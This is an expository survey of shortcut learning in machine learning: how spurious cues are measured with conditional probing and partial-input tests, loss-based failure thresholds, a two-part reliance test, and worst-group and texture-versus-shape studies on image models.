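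Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this problem by giving the baseline information, B, to both models:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

One model receives B and the input being studied, X. The other receives B and a constant placeholder. If B is the background and X is the photograph, adding the photograph to the background cue lowers the loss by 0.500 − 0.252 = 0.248 nats.

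Hewitt and colleagues developed the method to study what a language model's layers reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. For two successive layers of a model called ELMo, subtracting separate scores gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits, while the conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Giving both models access to the word itself thus halved the apparent drop between the layers.

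Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the conditional measure to tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full text contained 0.724 bits of information usable by the language model BERT, and a list of 50 potentially offensive words contained 0.490. To test whether these words were useful only because they signalled negative sentiment, the researchers compared a model that received the words with one that didn't, and gave both the tweet's sentiment. The words still added 0.482 bits, so sentiment explained almost none of their predictive value.

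Researchers can also test whether the rest of the text adds anything to the offensive words. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, tested this on the same tweets with a different model. They usually count an estimate as more than zero only if it exceeds 0.01 bits, because estimates can be slightly off even when the true value is zero. The rest of the text added more than 0.01 bits but less than 0.1. Whether the offensive words are enough to predict the label therefore depends on the tolerance.

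How the input is encoded also matters. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) measures what text adds to a series of numbers in forecasting. Its estimates cover only what a linear model can extract from one particular numerical encoding of the text. A low estimate could mean that the text contains no new information, or that the linear model can't extract that information from the encoding.

### Partial-input tests

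A partial-input test estimates how well a model can do without a part of the input that the intended rule needs. In SNLI, for example, a model that sees only the second sentence, called the hypothesis, cannot judge how it relates to the first, the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
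2. Remove everything else from the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Measure its performance on the reduced test set.

The natural baseline for a model trained on only part of the input is the label-prior loss if the test measures loss, or the share of the most common label if it measures accuracy. If the model clearly beats this baseline on enough held-out examples, that part of the input contains usable information about the label, and a model can beat the baseline on this dataset without following the intended rule. Hypothesis-only models easily beat it on SNLI.

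The conclusion depends on the missing part being necessary, and it does not show where the model learned the link. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that some models did very well on reading-comprehension questions without the correct passage. They suggest that the models relied partly on knowledge from earlier training on similar text, rather than only on patterns in the question dataset.

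### Why a high score does not convict the full model

A partial-input test trains a different model from the one being studied. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue that a high score shows that a model trained on the full input could ignore the missing part, but not that it does.

They tested this using SNLI and a related dataset in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. They selected examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, then edited the context so that the correct label changed. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise set in a green field. The edited premise put the girl on an ox in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis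 would still label it a contradiction, which would now be wrong.

There were 600 edited examples. The full-input model, a version of RoBERTa, labelled at least 75% correctly for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and only 42% for the eighth, "neutral" to "entailment". The model was clearly using the context in most cases, but the result does not rule out some reliance on the hypothesis.

Elazar and colleagues automated a similar test. They replaced the premise with one from a random example, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counted how often a model dropped its original non-neutral answer. On MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, models did so only 47% to 82% of the time. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD2.0, the corresponding figures were 98% to 99.5%. Partial-input models had done well on both datasets, so their scores did not predict whether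 the full models relied on the same information.

This swap can also miss a shortcut. Random pairs of sentences share few words, so a model that judges pairs by shared words would usually change its answer, as if it used the sentences' meaning.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) describe a cue that mattered greatly to some models and little to others. The task was to find the faulty step in an AI agent's log. In 310 of 311 logs from one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. This pattern was a side effect of how the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors.

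Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue but not the error. GPT-4.1, which had not been trained on these logs, lost 4 percentage points from an accuracy of 59%, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9 points. Models trained on the logs started at 99.7% or higher and lost between 31 and 99 points. A classifier without access to where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points, so the added text by itself explains only a small part of the larger losses.

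When these trained models used reasoning, at most 8.4% of their answers moved to the new last step. Their wrong answers were mostly other steps after the error. A test that counted only answers that followed the cue would have missed most of the models' dependence on it.

Two models with equal scores may still use different information. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only one turn at a time each identified 82 of 163 failures correctly, but only 36 of these were the same failures. The other 46 that GPT-4.1 identified were among the 81 that the classifier missed, so GPT-4.1 could not have found them by copying the classifier's answers.

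### Why a low score does not clear the dataset

A partial-input model may do badly because the cue lies in a combination of parts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI, one to the premise and one to the hypothesis:

| Label | Code words (premise + hypothesis) |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A+B, C+D, E+F |
| Contradiction | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neutral | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Each code word appears once with every label, so if all nine pairs are equally common, the lowest loss a model can reach when given only one of the two words is ln 3, or 1.099 nats. But a model given both words can reach a loss of 0 without understanding either sentence. Testing the premise and the hypothesis separately would not reveal this shortcut.

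They also looked for such combinations in the real dataset. A hypothesis-only version of BERT classified 70.1% of SNLI examples correctly. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only version had missed. In one case, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", although a person could not infer this from the noun. Similar training examples described children smiling at a camera.

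A low score can also mean that the model was too weak to find a cue. The loss of a trained partial-input model estimates the lowest loss that its class of models can reach. Training may not find the best predictor in that class, and a more capable class might do better. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers selected answers that fooled several partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, then solved it easily. BERT may have used the intended rule, but the simpler classifiers' failure is not evidence that it did.

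## How large a loss counts as a failure

Two thresholds are useful for judging a model's loss on a shifted test set. The model fails absolutely if its loss is higher than that of guessing without the input, and relatively if its loss is higher than that of the intended rule, even if it still beats guessing.

### A worked example

Suppose two labels are equally common, and each input contains one cue and one intended feature. In training, the cue matches the correct label 90% of the time and the intended feature matches it 77.5% of the time, and their errors are independent. On later data, the intended feature still matches the correct label 77.5% of the time, but the cue's rate, q, may be different.

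A model that uses only the cue reaches its lowest training loss by giving the label the cue suggests a probability of 0.9. Its weights do not change after training, so it keeps this confidence however unreliable the cue becomes. Its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 where the cue is right and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 where the cue is wrong. The average is

loss = 0.105q + 2.303(1 − q) = 2.303 − 2.197q

Guessing has a loss of 0.693 at every q. A predictor that uses only the intended feature and gives a probability of 0.775 to the label that feature suggests has a loss of 0.533 at every q.

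| Agreement rate q | Loss of the cue-only model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (as in training) | 0.325 | no failure |
| 0.85 | 0.435 | no failure |
| 0.75 | 0.655 | relative failure |
| 0.60 | 0.984 | absolute and relative failure |
| 0.50 | 1.204 | absolute and relative failure |
| 0.35 | 1.534 | absolute and relative failure |

The model's loss is exactly ln 10 − q ln 9, so it matches the loss from guessing when q = ln 5 / ln 9 ≈ 0.732. It matches the loss from using the intended feature when q ≈ 0.805.

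Accuracy gives different thresholds from loss. The cue-only model's accuracy is q, so it does worse than chance only if q is below 0.5, and worse than the intended feature only if q is below 0.775. At q = 0.6, the model is right more often than chance, but its loss is higher than that of guessing. Its answers could still be useful to someone who needs only those, but anyone acting on its probabilities would do better to assume 50%.

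A normalised score places the model between the two reference points:

score = (guessing loss − model's loss) / (guessing loss − intended-feature loss)

Guessing scores 0 and the intended feature scores 1. At q = 0.75, the cue-only model scores (0.693 − 0.655) / (0.693 − 0.533) = 0.24, so it has about a quarter of the intended feature's advantage over guessing. It scores 2.30 at q = 0.9, because the cue is the better predictor there, and −3.19 at q = 0.5. The ratio Ferrer and Ramos recommend uses only the label-prior loss as a reference point. Using the intended feature's loss as well makes the score unstable when that feature barely beats guessing, because the denominator is close to zero.

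Detecting small differences in loss also requires large test sets. With 1,000 examples at q = 0.75, the standard error of the cue-only model's loss is 0.030. Its loss is 0.038 lower than that of guessing, so the difference could be due to chance, although its accuracy of 75% is clearly above 50%.

### Separating a wrong rule from overconfidence

A model can follow the right rule and still have a high loss. Suppose it uses only the intended feature and ignores the spurious cue, but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Its loss is 1.044, well above the loss from guessing.

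Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, divide cross-entropy into calibration error, which correcting the model's output probabilities could remove, and refinement error, which remains after the best possible correction. They estimate refinement error with temperature scaling, which multiplies the logarithms of the model's probabilities by one number, β, and converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. They choose the β that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled examples. Because β cannot be negative, the scaling changes the model's confidence without reversing its answers.

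Rescaling lowers the overconfident model's loss from 1.044 to 0.533, the loss of the intended feature used properly. The cue-only model improves too, but only as far as the cue allows:

| Model | Loss before rescaling | Loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Intended feature, always 99% confident | 1.044 | 0.533 |
| Cue only, q = 0.75 | 0.655 | 0.562 |
| Cue only, q = 0.60 | 0.984 | 0.673 |
| Cue only, q = 0.50 | 1.204 | 0.693 |

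At q = 0.6, then, overconfidence causes the absolute failure and the cue-only rule causes the relative one. In this example, rescaling also makes the loss thresholds match those for accuracy. After rescaling, the cue-only model does worse than the intended feature when q is below 0.775 and stops beating guessing when q falls to 0.5.

Rescaling needs correct labels from the shifted data, so it can help diagnose a failure, but the failure still counts because users of the original model get the original probabilities. The correction must also be simple. At q = 0.35, a correction that could swap the two labels would turn the misleading cue into a useful one and reach a loss of 0.647, which is lower than the 0.693 from guessing. Temperature scaling cannot swap the labels, so it can only lower the loss to 0.693.

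### A two-part test

A failure on a shifted test set does not by itself show that the model took a shortcut. The following test combines elements that appear separately in several papers. A model relies completely on a given cue if it meets two conditions:

1. On new data from the training distribution, its loss is clearly below the label-prior loss.
2. On data where the cue carries no information about the label and nothing else has changed, its loss after rescaling is no lower than the label-prior loss.

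"Clearly" means by more than sampling error could explain. The cue-only model meets both conditions, with losses of 0.325 and 0.693. The model that uses only the intended feature has a loss of 0.533 on both kinds of data, so it does not meet the second. The first condition is included to rule out a model that always guesses, which meets only the second.

The second condition concerns what the model can do without the cue, so it uses an uninformative cue instead of a reversed one. A test with a reversed cue also measures how much following the cue lowers the model's performance.

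The closest published version uses accuracy. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, replace one part of each input with the same part of a randomly chosen example, which breaks that part's link to the label. With two balanced classes, they conclude that a model relies only on part S if randomising S reduces accuracy to 50% and randomising everything except S leaves accuracy unchanged. They also check that the model's raw scores follow S in both cases.

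In one dataset, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half of the image was enough to determine the label. A measure of how well the network's scores separated the classes fell to 0.5, the chance level, when they randomised the digits, but stayed at 1.0 when they randomised the vehicles.

Their second requirement is stricter than anything in the two-part test, and it matters when a cue works only in combination with something else. Feng and colleagues made a dataset with code words in the premise and the hypothesis. If a model relied on the pair, randomising the word in the premise would reduce the model to guessing, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model ignored the word in the hypothesis.

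*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) applies a similar idea to single answers from language models. It counts a chain of reasoning as a shortcut if the final answer passes the check when a hint or loophole is present but fails once the researchers remove that hint or loophole. This works best when lucky guesses are rare, because with two equally likely labels, a model that relied entirely on the hint would still be right half the time without it.

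### Attraction, switching and failure

Relying on a cue is different from failing because of it. Hongmin Li proves this for a small linear classifier in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026). The label Y, the intended feature Z and the cue S are each +1 or −1. The classifier computes w_Z·Z + w_S·S and predicts the sign of the result. Training minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)(w_Z² + w_S²).

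Li measures a feature's reliability by its correlation with the label, which is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The cue's correlation is ρ and the intended feature's is γ. The worked example uses the settings from Li's simulation, where ρ is 0.80 in training (90% agreement) and γ is 0.55 (77.5% agreement).

The first theorem covers an intended feature that is always right and a cue whose training correlation is above 0 but below 1. Training then gives the cue a positive weight, but always a smaller one than the feature's:

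0 < w_S < w_Z

The proof separates examples where the cue and the feature agree from those where they conflict. The score for the correct label is w_Z + w_S when they agree and w_Z − w_S when they conflict. Training makes both scores positive because the feature is right in both cases, and it makes the score for agreement larger because agreement is more common. So w_S must be positive, since the score is larger when they agree, and w_Z must be larger than w_S, since the score is still positive when they conflict.

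This classifier never gives a wrong answer, however the cue changes later. But its loss rises if the cue becomes less reliable than in training, because its confidence is lower on conflict examples.

The theorem does not cover a cue that is always right in training. The training data would then contain no conflict examples, and the penalty would make the two weights equal. The score on a later conflict example would be exactly zero, so neither the cue nor the feature would decide the prediction.

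In the second theorem, the intended feature can also be wrong, and its errors are independent of the cue's. If the cue's training correlation is higher than γ, the classifier gives the cue's answer on every input. The reason is easiest to see without the penalty, when the best weight for each property is the log-odds of that property being right. In the worked example, the weights are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the cue and ln(0.775/0.225) = 1.24 for the feature, so the classifier follows the cue whenever the two disagree.

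On a test set where the cue's correlation is ρ_test, the classifier's error rate exceeds that of the intended rule by (γ − ρ_test)/2. The test data thus decide whether the switch does any damage:

| Event | Condition | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction: the cue gets a positive weight | training correlation above 0 | training agreement above 50% |
| Switching: the classifier always follows the cue | training correlation above γ | training agreement above 77.5% |
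| Relative failure after switching | test correlation below γ | test agreement below 77.5% |
| Absolute failure after switching | test correlation below 0 | test agreement below 50% |

The failure conditions in the table concern errors. As the worked example showed, the thresholds for loss also depend on the model's confidence.

In the simulation, Li trained classifiers on 20 to 600 examples, with 1,400 repetitions at each of 15 training-set sizes, and evaluated the same classifiers on two test sets. The cue's correlation with the label was −0.30 in the first set, where they agreed on 35% of examples, and 0.70 in the second, where they agreed on 85%. A classifier that follows the cue therefore has an error rate of 65% on the first set and 15% on the second, compared with 22.5% for the intended rule. The simulated classifiers approached absolute failure on the first set but made fewer errors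 than the intended rule on the second.

Li also considers a learner that picks whichever of the two rules made fewer mistakes in training. With n examples, it picks the cue with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ − γ)²/8), which is 99% for n = 600 in this example. More data of the same kind makes it more certain to pick the cue.

The proofs assume a linear classifier, two-valued inputs and independent mistakes. Li presents the simulation as a check on the theorems, not as evidence about real benchmarks. But even without those assumptions, a shifted test misses a shortcut if the shift leaves the cue reliable enough. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks have this flaw. Ordinary training often gets the highest accuracy on their shifted data, which the paper attributes to the spurious correlations not changing in harmful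 ways.

### Predictors that never do worse than guessing

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, compare predictors with a baseline that predicts the label without using the input, and prove that certain predictors never do worse than this baseline. They consider a family of distributions that differ only in how often each cue appears with each label. The label frequencies and the way label and cue together produce the input stay the same. The worked example forms such a family as q varies.

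Their predictor takes three steps to build:

1. Make the cue independent of the label, for example by giving training examples different weights. In the worked example, an example where the cue agrees with the label gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a conflict example gets 0.5/0.1 = 5.
2. Find a representation, meaning a summary of the input, for which the cue adds no further information about the label in the reweighted data. They call such a representation "uncorrelating".
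3. Predict the label from this representation, using the probabilities that hold in the reweighted data.

These probabilities depend only on what all the distributions in the family share. Puli and colleagues show that on each of them, the predictor's average log-probability for the correct label equals the baseline's plus an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences. These divergences measure how far apart two distributions are and are never negative, so the predictor's loss is never higher than the label-prior loss. In the worked example, the intended feature is an uncorrelating representation, and its advantage is 0.160 nats at every q.

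Many representations meet the requirement, including one that keeps no information and so only matches the baseline. A further theorem shows that, among these uncorrelating representations, the one with the most information about the label in the reweighted data has the lowest loss on every distribution in the family.

The second step is needed even when the cue is independent of the label, because some features mix the two. Suppose the label is a number y, and the cue z averages a·y, where a sets the strength and direction of their link. The model sees x₁, which is y − z plus noise, and x₂, which is y + z plus noise. If a is 0, the cue gives no information about the label, but x₂ is still useful because it contains y. On average x₂ equals (1 + a)y, so as y increases, x₂ rises when a is 0 and falls when a is −2. The sum x₁ + x₂ is safe to use because the cue cancels out.

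A model can therefore beat guessing when the cue is uninformative and still do worse than guessing when the cue's link to the label reverses strongly enough. A model that does not meet the second condition of the two-part test does not rely completely on the cue, but it may still fall below the baseline on some test data.

Puli and colleagues trained networks on three image tasks in which a spurious cue matched the label 90% of the time, then tested them on images in which it matched 10% of the time. The cues were the colour of a handwritten digit, the background behind a bird, and differences between two collections of chest X-rays. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on each task.

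| Task | Ordinary training, familiar data | Ordinary training, reversed cue | Their method (reweighting), reversed cue | Reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 91% | 66% | 83% | 90% |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 89% | 37% | 61% | none available |

The reference for the digits is the best accuracy possible without colour, and for the birds it is the accuracy of a model trained on data in which the background was unrelated to the species. Ordinary training failed in absolute terms on the digits and X-rays, but only relative to the reference on the birds, at least when measured by accuracy. The results do not include losses, and a model that was right 66% of the time but always 90% confident would have a loss of 0.852, which is worse than guessing.

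The guarantee also depends on carrying out the steps exactly. A second version of the method, which generated artificial images instead of reweighting real ones, averaged 41% on the X-rays. Puli and colleagues suggest the generated images were not good enough.

### Equal loss in every setting

Another approach requires a model's loss to stay the same when the cue's link to the label changes. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, call this risk invariance. They consider a family of distributions much like that of Puli and colleagues, in which label frequencies stay fixed while the link between label and cue varies. Any predictor that ignores the cue is risk invariant.

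The criterion tests only whether a model's loss stays the same across settings, so a constant guess also meets it, with a loss of 0.693 at every q. A model that uses the intended feature well but relies very slightly on the cue fails the criterion, even if it beats the constant guess in every setting. In the worked example, such a model could have a loss of 0.52 when the cue is always right and 0.55 when it is always wrong.

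Makar and colleagues address this by seeking the risk-invariant predictor with the lowest loss. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best predictor for data in which cue and label are independent is also the best risk-invariant one. In the worked example, this is the intended-feature predictor, which has a loss of 0.533. When the criterion also requires the lowest loss, it gives the same threshold as relative failure.

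### Comparing conflicting pairs

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines shortcuts by comparing a model's answers on pairs of inputs, and uses this definition to analyse training. Suppose each image shows a red or green digit, and the label depends on whether the digit is below 5. The first kind of pair has different colours but the same digit class, and the second has the same colour but different digit classes. For each kind, S is the share of pairs where the model gives both images the same answer, minus the share where both images have the same label.

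Colour is a shortcut relative to the digit if S is lower for the pairs that differ in colour than for the pairs that differ in digit class. Half the difference between the two values is the "shortcut bias". The definition gives these values for three simple models:

| Model | S, pairs that differ in colour | S, pairs that differ in digit class | Shortcut bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by colour | −1 | 1 | 1 |
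| Goes by digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the same answer | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two results are desirable, but the third means that colour counts as a shortcut even for a model that ignores its input. The two-part test excludes such a model, which does not beat the baseline on familiar data.

Li and colleagues also prove that if some core feature determines the label perfectly, every model with an accuracy above 0 and below 100% has a shortcut feature. They conclude that existing models almost inevitably face the risk of shortcut learning. The proof uses the model's own answers as the shortcut feature. When two inputs have the same label but the model gives them different answers, this feature also differs, so S takes its lowest possible value, −1, for that pair. A network that misclassified one scratched image in 10,000 would therefore have a shortcut feature.

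The theorem therefore shows how broad the definition is, but it gives no evidence that real models depend on properties such as colour or background. The two-part test would have the same weakness if researchers could choose the cue by looking at the model's answers, so they need to specify it independently of those answers. Assuming that a core feature exists is also a strong assumption. The worked example has none, because its intended feature is wrong 22.5% of the time.

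### Partly reliant models

The cue-only model is a simplification, because the best predictor for the worked example's training data uses both the cue and the feature. It gives their shared answer a probability of 0.97 when they agree, and gives the cue's answer a probability of 0.72 when they conflict. Its training loss is 0.265.

This model always answers with the cue, so its accuracy is 50% when the cue is uninformative, and by that measure it relies on the cue completely. Its loss on the same data is 0.936, but rescaling lowers this to 0.656, slightly better than guessing. The model is less confident when the feature contradicts the cue, so its probabilities still contain some information from the feature. Judged by its rescaled loss, it narrowly fails to meet the second condition.

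A graded measure handles such cases better than a yes-or-no test. One option is the share of its advantage over guessing that a model loses when the cue becomes uninformative. After rescaling, this share is 100% for the model that uses only the cue, 0% for the model that uses only the intended feature, and 91% for the model that uses both.

Real image classifiers can be much further from complete reliance on a shortcut. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of photographs from nine classes and pasted them onto other backgrounds. When the backgrounds came from randomly chosen classes, ten networks classified 54% to 78% of the images correctly, far above the 11% expected from guessing, and none of them meets the second condition.

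All ten networks still did better when the background came from the correct class, by 6 to 22 percentage points. The network with the largest gap fell from 76.2% to 54.2% accuracy, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. The network with the smallest gap fell from 82.3% to 76.3%, losing about 8% of its advantage.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on images with random backgrounds. On new images with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a similar network trained on the original photographs. The second network had a large relative failure but was not close to absolute failure. The two-part test would miss this, so it should not be the only test of a model that people intend to use.

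### Noisy tasks

In the worked example, 0.533 is the lowest possible loss without the cue. Networks reach near-zero losses on easy image tasks, but comparing 0.533 with zero here would make even the intended rule look like a failure.

Very noisy tasks also make the second condition easy to meet. If the intended feature were right only 55% of the time, its loss would be 0.688, just 0.005 below the loss from guessing. This gap would reach two standard errors only with about 1,600 test examples. On a smaller set, a model that used both the cue and the feature would seem to rely on the cue alone. Even the intended rule would be hard to tell from guessing, so the test result is hard to interpret unless researchers also report the intended-feature loss.

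### Test sets that are harder for other reasons

A shifted test set may differ from the training data in more than the cue. Suppose the new images in the worked example are blurred, so that the intended feature is right only 60% of the time. A model that uses only this feature, and still gives its answers a probability of 0.775, has a loss of 0.750. This is higher than the 0.693 from guessing, even though the model never uses the cue. Rescaling lowers the loss to 0.673, but with enough blur the rescaled loss would also reach 0.693, and the model would seem to meet the second condition.

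Restoring the cue on the same blurred images distinguishes the two models. The feature-only model's loss does not change, while the cue-only model's loss returns to 0.325. If a model cannot beat guessing on the new images even with the cue restored, the images are too hard for it and the test is inconclusive.

Xiao and colleagues included this control by also testing networks on objects pasted onto new backgrounds from the correct class. For the network with the smallest gap, accuracy fell from 96.2% on the original photographs to 82.3% with these backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Only 6 of the roughly 20 points lost therefore depended on the background's class, and the rest came with the cutting and pasting. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes the comparison image by image, pairing two versions only if they show the same object in the same place.

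Researchers cannot always restore a cue this easily. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, discusses detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Its training images come from Europe and its test images from North America. Wheat density varies by region, and densely packed heads are harder to detect, so a lower score on the North American images might only mean that those images are harder.

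*WILDS* recommends separating the two explanations by keeping the test images fixed and changing the training data. A second model is trained on images from both regions, and both models are tested on the same North American images. If the second does much better, the difficulty of the images cannot explain the first model's score. This would show that the shift lowered the score but not why, since the second model has also learned from North American light and wheat varieties. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) makes the same distinction for systems that detect faked speech, between a change in recording conditions, which degrades almost any model, and a shortcut, which causes a selective failure.

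Covering part of an image to remove a cue can lower accuracy even if the model did not rely on that cue. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) recommends applying the same masks to classes that have no shortcut, and placing masks of equal size at random. If accuracy falls just as much with these control masks, losing the cue did not cause the drop.

The kind of mistake can also help show whether a shortcut caused the loss. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that should follow verbal instructions but may rely on what they see instead. The experimenters pair a visual cue for one task with an instruction for another. They measure how often the robot succeeds and, separately, how often it attempts the task the cue suggests. If a robot attempts the right task but drops the object, its success rate falls without any rise in the rate at which it attempts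 the cued task.

With only two labels, this method adds no information, because every mistake on a conflict example matches the cue. With more labels, it can underestimate reliance on the cue, as it would have for the models trained on AI agents' logs in Xu and Gao's experiment.

### Failures hidden in an average

The average loss over a whole test set can hide a failure on part of it. Suppose the cue is right 95% of the time in four-fifths of a test set and 10% of the time in the rest. Overall, the cue is right 78% of the time (q = 0.78), so the cue-only model is slightly more accurate than the intended feature. Its average loss is 0.589, which is below that of guessing. On the remaining fifth, its accuracy is 10% and its loss is 2.083.

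Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that average scores on real benchmarks can hide these failures. Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data too, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues show that the pattern can result from averaging over very different examples, and they use a method called OODSelect to find the subsets that the average hides.

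## Shortcuts in image models

Average accuracy can hide a failure, so researchers who test image models often report worst-group accuracy instead. They divide the test images by label and cue and give the accuracy on the combination where the model does worst.

### Backgrounds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used this measure on Waterbirds, the dataset behind the earlier bird examples. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land. The two labels and two backgrounds combine into four groups.

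Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show waterbirds on land. The other group sizes in this table follow from the 95% split. The last two columns show the accuracy of two simple rules in each group.

| Group | Training images | Go by background | Always answer "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | about 3,500 | 100% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | about 180 | 0% | 100% |
| Waterbird on water | about 1,060 | 100% | 0% |
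| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 0% |

With the groups in these proportions, the background rule has an average accuracy of 95% and the constant answer about 77%. Both have a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while a coin flip would get 50% in every group.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network pretrained on other photographs, until it labelled every training image correctly. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. They judged the worst-group result a failure because it was so far below the network's average. The network was still using more than the background, since 60.0% is better than a coin flip and far better than the background rule would score.

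A network trained for only one pass through the data came much closer to classifying birds by background alone, with an average accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Longer training made the network also fit the examples where bird and background conflict, but the training data had only 56 waterbirds on land, and much of what the network learned about the rare groups did not generalize to new birds.

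On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious cue was gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Worst-group accuracy is an average over all the examples in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds and found that most of the training methods it compared had notably lower worst-group accuracy as a result.

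### Texture and shape

A background is outside the object, so most people would agree that a classifier should not depend on it. It is harder to rule out texture as a legitimate cue, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images, from 16 categories, to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

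The comparison here is with human behaviour. An image of a cat with an elephant's skin has no correct label, so these percentages do not show that the networks failed at a task.

In another experiment, which did have correct labels, they repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a guide to the label. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five, which random guessing would achieve 0.5% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on normal images and 16.4% on repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted images scored 79.0% on them, so the labels were still largely recoverable. The ordinary network therefore failed badly relative to what was possible, but still did much better than guessing. Some of its loss may come from the unfamiliar look of the paintings rather than the missing texture.

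Training on the repainted images also raised ResNet-50's preference for shape from 22% to 81%. Ordinary ImageNet does little to make a network learn overall shape, because small patches are often enough to classify the images. A network that could only combine evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches scored 70.0% on normal images, but 10.0% when trained and tested on repainted ones.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenged the experiment with conflicting cues. They had three objections to its design:

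- The transferred textures included colours and pieces of outline, so a network that chose the texture's category was not necessarily using texture.
- The texture covered the whole picture, including the background, which gave it an advantage over the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

They instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Their test used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, with 20 human participants. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. This table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

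| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, was the closest to people.

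The comparison between texture and shape is uneven, though. By the paper's measurements on ImageNet photographs, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the networks' accuracy more. Tests that remove a cue can also underestimate a network's preference for it. If texture and shape both indicate "elephant", a network that normally relies on texture may still get the right answer from shape when the texture is gone.

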